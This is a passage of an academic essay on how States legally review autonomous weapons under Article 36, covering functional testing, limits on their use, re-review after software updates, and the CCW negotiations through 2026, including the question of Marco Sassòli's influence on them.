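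In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Copeland (2025) proposes adding a "functional review" to the usual steps States take to determine whether such weapons are lawful. For each targeting function the software performs, the reviewer identifies the rules that govern it, the standard of compliance and the settings in which the weapon will operate. The reviewer then obtains performance data, analyses the legal risk in each setting, and determines how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it.

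The tests use realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. They may show that a weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. From such a review, a commander could learn that the weapon distinguishes tanks from lorries in open desert but has not done so reliably in snow. That would come much closer than a single error rate to establishing the foreseeable effects that Sassòli's argument requires. It also fits Buchan's view that reviewers should inform commanders how they can use a complex weapon lawfully, as well as decide whether they may have it.

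The approach has two weaknesses. Reviewers can test only the scenarios they think of, and the enemy will look for others. Copeland also leaves each State to design its own process, so two States could set different standards of compliance and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Australia included the functional step in its revised review guide and planned in March 2024 to try it out over the following 12 to 24 months.

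### Limits on targets, place and duration

A reviewer may be able to show that a weapon is predictable enough in some settings, even if not in all. Sanders and Copeland see restrictions on use as a proper result of a review when a weapon cannot predictably and reliably comply with IHL. Heyns suggested at the Red Cross meeting that reviews could limit when and where a weapon is used and require training and licences for operators. Israel told the UN meeting that people could simplify a weapon's environment by restricting its territory, targets and tasks.

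The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship remains a military objective between the weapon's activation and the strike, while a hotel that houses troops may stop being one as soon as they leave. The ICRC would also limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Most existing systems already operate under similar conditions. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

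These limits make the battlefield more like the test range and reduce the opportunities for error. If a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle it encounters, and the encounters are independent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of attacking at least one of five vehicles. With 100 vehicles, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. A commander who shortens the mission therefore reduces the danger, even without knowing the exact error rate.

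Limits depend on reliable enforcement. If an enemy feeds a weapon false navigation signals, the weapon may leave its permitted area while its software still calculates that it is inside. Armies may also let the limits slip, which a participant at the Red Cross meeting called "mission creep". Limits are still the most convincing remedy, because they do not depend on detecting mistakes afterwards. A weapon with fixed software that attacks radars for an hour over empty sea could meet Sassòli's condition, but the same evidence would not support sending it to search for fighters in a city.

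### Review after updates

According to the ICRC, the duty to review a modified weapon again also applies when machine learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. McKee and Colclough describe similar US Army rules. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its original legal opinion is no longer valid, and a central office must review the weapon again.

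An update may also change what kind of weapon a system is. The Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* gives the example of the Fury, a US aircraft that can propose attacks but will probably need a person to authorise them. A later software update could remove that need and trigger a new review.

McKee and Colclough doubt that a central office could review retrained software quickly enough, since an army may have to retrain it within hours of an enemy putting tyres on its tanks. They suggest that legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters review the basic system and let regional commands review modifications. They also propose a board that could fast-track urgent cases.

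These proposals would produce a legal opinion sooner, but without the evidence to support it. Software retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres might start to attack lorries that carry tyres, so it would have to be tested for that error. Simulations can run thousands of trials in a few hours, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated battlefield is realistic. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers would have the technical knowledge to review complex artificial intelligence in the field, or access to experts who have it. It would be safer for headquarters to specify in advance which changes regional commands may approve and which tests each change must pass.

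The United States requires an additional review for some autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior defence officials must approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Repeated reviews cannot cover a weapon that changes its own targeting during an attack, because nobody has examined the version that strikes. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. This is a problem for Sassòli because his definition of autonomous weapons, taken from a 2011 ICRC report, includes systems that learn or adapt. If people can limit a weapon's autonomy, as he assumes, engineers could prevent the weapon from altering its targeting functions in the field and use the data it records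 to train a new version for testing and review.

The ICRC is also sceptical of complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. The better objection is that these probabilities may be unknown in the setting where a commander wants to use the swarm. Probability alone cannot be the objection, since commanders rely on it whenever they use artillery.

### Monitoring in use

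Copeland would extend the review over the weapon's whole life. In an "informative" stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. In a "determinative" stage, before anyone uses the weapon in conflict, reviewers decide whether it is lawful. In a "governance" stage, they check that it remains lawful in service. Sassòli's later definition of human control similarly requires someone to study the weapon's behaviour after each use.

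Monitoring is most useful when it detects unfamiliar conditions before a mistake occurs. Engineers could compare the sensor data with the test data and withdraw the weapon if the two differ too much. In the harvest example, a sudden increase in tractors would be a warning even if the weapon had not yet attacked one.

A person who supervises the weapon in real time may also be able to stop an attack. The ICRC wants designers to make this possible or, where it is not possible, to install a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. Supervision helps little if the strike takes a fraction of a second or the enemy jams the link to the weapon.

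Counting mistakes afterwards is a slow way to discover a fault. If an update raised the rate of wrongful attacks from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an army would carry out 100 engagements on average before the first such attack occurred. Someone would then have to establish what the weapon had struck, which is hard in territory the enemy controls.

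## Whether reviews are enough: the debate among States since 2014

Autonomous weapons are difficult to test. Some governments respond by calling for better reviews under existing law, while others want a treaty because they doubt that reviews can ever be enough. Sassòli takes a position between the two, holding that existing law applies but that States should agree on what it requires when a machine carries out the attack.

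### Existing law with better reviews

Matthew Waxman, not Sassòli, was assigned to speak about Article 36 at the UN meeting in May 2014. According to Wareham, Waxman argued that IHL already provides a robust system for regulating new technology and that a ban would be unnecessary and inappropriate. Nils Melzer agreed that existing law was adequate. Both thought autonomous weapons might avoid harm that human emotion causes, and Waxman thought banning them in advance could have a moral downside.

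Legal reviews have a practical advantage over a treaty. A reviewer examines one real system with known sensors and targets, whereas treaty negotiators have to define a whole class of weapons before most of them exist. Waxman warned that requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many systems already in service. Israel wanted States to assess each system case by case. The United States asked how anyone could call a weapon illegal in itself if an army could use it lawfully.

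Both lawyers thought reviews needed improvement. Melzer proposed that governments jointly develop guidance for Article 36 reviews and seek consensus on ethical limits, and Waxman wanted more transparency and an exchange of best practices. Any government could also broaden its own reviews without waiting for a treaty. The Netherlands told the meeting that its expert committee considers ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones.

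But guidance helps only States that review their weapons, and Peter Asaro pointed out that few had formal reviews. Australia asked whether States could reach different conclusions about whether a weapon was autonomous and how an army would use it. They could, and no outside body would settle the disagreement. Belarus objected that if the existence of relevant law were enough, States might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms control negotiations.

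India asked whether Article 36 would suffice, since States had drafted it when humans were central to the use of force. Its wording covers every new weapon, but India's doubt is about the underlying assumption that a person will apply the targeting rules after the review. Waxman could reply that reviewers can also examine the targeting software, as Copeland's functional review does. Article 36 leaves the method to each State, though, so a government whose reviewers still leave those rules to the commander can say that it has complied.

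### Agreement on what the law means

Sassòli told the same meeting that States must interpret existing law for the specific features of autonomous weapons. Better procedures and more testing do not remove this need, because two reviewers could study the same test results for a weapon and still disagree about whether "feasible" precautions include circling for an hour to get a clearer view.

In the discussion after Sassòli's talk, Sweden said that IHL effectively precluded the use of autonomous weapons for the time being, because machines would not soon be capable of the subjective decisions that targeting requires. Sassòli denied that the law requires subjective decisions. A Swedish reviewer who followed the government's view would therefore have rejected a weapon that Sassòli's reading of the same rules might allow.

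States can settle such questions without amending Additional Protocol I. The law of treaties requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement among a treaty's parties about its meaning. Reaching such an agreement through the CCW is difficult because its membership differs from the Protocol's. The United States and Turkey take part in the CCW talks but are not parties to the Protocol, and they can accept a common text while denying that it states their legal obligations. An agreed interpretation may also be almost as hard to negotiate as a new rule, since governments know that it will determine which weapons they may keep.

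### New binding rules

At a meeting in May 2014, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked for new law, calling autonomous weapons' inability to comply with existing law a major problem. Five States (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) explicitly called for a ban. Pakistan described such a weapon as a killing machine rather than an ordinary weapon, and considered it "highly debatable" to apply the same principles to it.

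There can be a case for a treaty even if some autonomous weapons are lawful today. Suppose a reviewer approves a weapon that attacks soldiers, on condition that the army uses it only in an empty desert. The decision may be correct, but other States may copy the weapon, an armed group may capture it, and a police force may want to use it in riots. An Article 36 review covers whether the reviewing State's own normal or expected use would be lawful, and that use does not include any of these.

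The ICRC came to support this position gradually. In 2011 it only called on States to consider the issues carefully before developing such weapons. In 2021 it recommended new binding rules in a position paper, which it later republished (ICRC, 2022). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for two rules that go beyond existing IHL. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or that have people as their target profile. The other would make the ICRC's recommended limit on targets binding, so that autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature.

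The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violations. It also expects such weapons to spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

Rules of this kind would make reviews easier. A treaty ban would apply at the first step of the review, where the reviewer would only have to establish whether the weapon targets people, not estimate how often it mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighting one. The ban would also rule out the machine Sassòli hoped for, one that recognises surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier does. Supporters of a ban have to accept that loss or argue that nobody will build such a machine. They can cite as a precedent the ban on blinding lasers that CCW members adopted in 1995, before armies had used them in war.

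### Timing, shared experience and public conscience

Participants at the Red Cross meeting in March 2014 had already divided along similar lines. According to the ICRC, some considered existing law sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new rule requiring and defining meaningful human control. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so the speakers are not named and these remarks cannot be attributed to Sassòli.

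The ICRC recorded no doubt that the duty to review new weapons covers autonomous ones. One speaker would have exempted open-ended research from review, but not research for a specific weapon programme. This distinction is hard to apply to software first written for civilian use. Under it, the duty would begin when the weapon programme adopts the software, and by then the original developers may have made many of the choices that determine its errors.

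Participants also discussed whether States should share their experience of reviews. Sharing would be especially useful without standard tests, but governments have a reason to hold back, because a frank account of how a weapon failed its tests would also help an enemy.

The disagreement about the Martens clause continued in May. Melzer said the clause was not a binding rule, and Waxman said it imposed no additional requirements. The United States objected that if public opinion determined which weapons were acceptable, the law would change whenever opinion did. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in technology. India considered the clause an important reference point but perhaps not an adequate filter for new weapons. India's caution seems right, because the clause refers to humanity and public conscience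 but gives reviewers no way to measure either, and surveys in two countries could support opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### From the chair's report to a draft text

The chair, Ambassador Simon-Michel, reported on the May meeting under his own responsibility. His report reflected wide interest in meaningful human control, according to Wareham, and listed a pre-emptive ban as one possible way forward. In November 2014 the United States asked States to focus on weapon reviews. That focus would have moved the talks towards Waxman's approach, in which governments compare and improve what they already do.

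States kept a broader agenda at further informal meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the 2016 meeting's mandate was to discuss further "the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Unlike the 2014 meeting, it could agree by consensus on recommendations. That December, the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

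In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. Principle (e) repeats the test in Article 36 but adds that States apply it in accordance with their obligations under international law. This phrase allowed States that are not party to Additional Protocol I to support the principle without conceding that they had a duty to conduct reviews.

States still held the three positions of 2014 in the next decade. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists proposals including a binding instrument, a non-binding one, clarification of how to implement existing obligations, and no further legal measures. Clarifying existing obligations comes closest to what Sassòli wanted. It was hard for the group to choose among the proposals because the mandate in the United Nations (2022) report required it to work by consensus, which in practice gives every State a veto.

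In 2023 States asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the Dutch chair responded with a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 States had taken this view. Australia pursued the other approach, convening expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the 2025 meeting, government experts described their national practices, much as Waxman had recommended.

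### The wording on reviews

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provides that States, "in addition to their legal obligations, should" conduct legal reviews "in the study, development, acquisition, or adoption of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). The reviewer has to determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited by international law". The text encourages States to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A separate paragraph calls for another review when a modification has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

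Most of this repeats Article 36, but "should" is weaker than the treaty's wording. Read literally, the sentence turns a duty that parties to the Protocol already have into a recommendation on top of their duties. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported a complaint about this from an online consultation in January. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations".

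By the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the chair had replaced "should" with "must, in accordance with their legal obligations under international law". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, delegations then argued over the scope of the duty. Ukraine said that some States outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none. It described reviews as an emerging standard of international law that the text could help to develop. Peru wanted to delete the words "as appropriate" because governments might read them as permission to skip a review.

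Several delegations also wanted to remove the paragraph on modified weapons. Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it. The United Kingdom accepted it but preferred to require a new review after a "material" change rather than a "substantial" one, because reviewers are more familiar with the "material" standard. The choice could matter a great deal for software, because even minor retraining can change what a weapon attacks, and neither standard specifies how much testing is needed to detect such a change.

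On the last day, before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated how it read the text. According to the United Nations transcript, it listed paragraph 37, which by then dealt with legal reviews, among the paragraphs that used "must", and it understood the word to reflect only the obligations each State already had. It accepted the text as "a technical reference" but denied that this amounted to recognising settled customary law. This is a serious problem for Sassòli's hope that States will agree on how to read the law, because they may agree on the wording and still disagree about whether it binds them.

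### The outcome in 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could bring large advantages, a view close to the first position of 2014.

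The final negotiations removed some of the language most relevant to testing. The ICRC's working paper notes that the July draft had required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, design and development. Utrecht University had argued earlier in the session that the draft would preserve the idea without this language, because it also prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. That prohibition does preserve the principle, but reviewers lose an explicit standard for the targeting software and have to infer one from a rule about effects.

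The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority early in the week supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates then disputed what the protocol would do. One version would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing law and added new rules only "where necessary", which combined Sassòli's aim with that of Human Rights Watch. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

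The group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). Until States agree on something more, the legal basis for the duty to review an autonomous weapon is the same as in 2014. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could write stricter rules there, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

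### Evidence of Sassòli's influence

Governments had access to Sassòli's argument through his two invited talks and printed summary, but this is not evidence that any State changed its position because of him.

The replies are better evidence, but there are few. France asked Sassòli directly what he meant by "predictable". The ICRC observed that the legal panel's presentations, which included Waxman's and Melzer's as well as his, relied on "many assumptions and unknowns". Canada asked how reviews might evolve and Switzerland recommended discussing them further, but reviews were Waxman's subject. In the same discussion, the Netherlands said that predictability was key, shortly after Sassòli had called it imperative. A Dutch ambassador later chaired the group whose July 2026 draft required predictability. This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the requirement came from Sassòli.

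Several passages in the December 2025 text resemble Sassòli's views. One states that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". The United States had made a similar point at the UN meeting the day before Sassòli spoke, saying that machines only implement human decisions. The text also prohibits the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC traces this rule to the older prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so the drafters could have reached it without Sassòli. The ICRC may even have influenced him, since he took his definition of autonomous weapons from it.

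Later citations do not show whether Sassòli influenced the debate. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 cites only UN documents and the ICRC's own publications. The rolling text cites no scholars, so the absence of his name means little. In the September debate, Utrecht University argued that precautions and proportionality presuppose the ability to foresee an attack's effects. This is very close to his reasoning, but the university did not name him.

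The December 2025 version of the text restates the duties of proportionality and precaution and requires human judgement and control. But it does not include the indicators for proportionality or the standard for comparing machines with human beings that Sassòli had wanted States to agree on.
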